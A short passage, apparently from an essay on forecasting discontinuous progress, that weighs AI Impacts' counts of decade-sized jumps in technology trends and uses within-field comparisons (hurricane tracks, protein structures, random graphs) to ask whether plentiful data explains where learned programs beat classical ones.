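One in three may also be close to the rate for trends in general. AI Impacts found a jump of ten years or more in 13 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. It found such a jump in only 2 of 6 trends that tracked something closer to what people wanted from a product, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. The number of instances solved and the error in a storm's position are also close to what people want. Six trends is a very small sample, and because shares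 from this collection are upper limits, even one in three may be too high.

Comparisons within a field are more reliable, because the incumbent programs, the chips and the scoring stay nearly the same while the data varies. Two such comparisons, hurricane tracks against hurricane strength and proteins with many known relatives against proteins with few, favor the data explanation. But a classical program still won on the random graphs that Wu and colleagues used, which is evidence that plentiful data is not sufficient.
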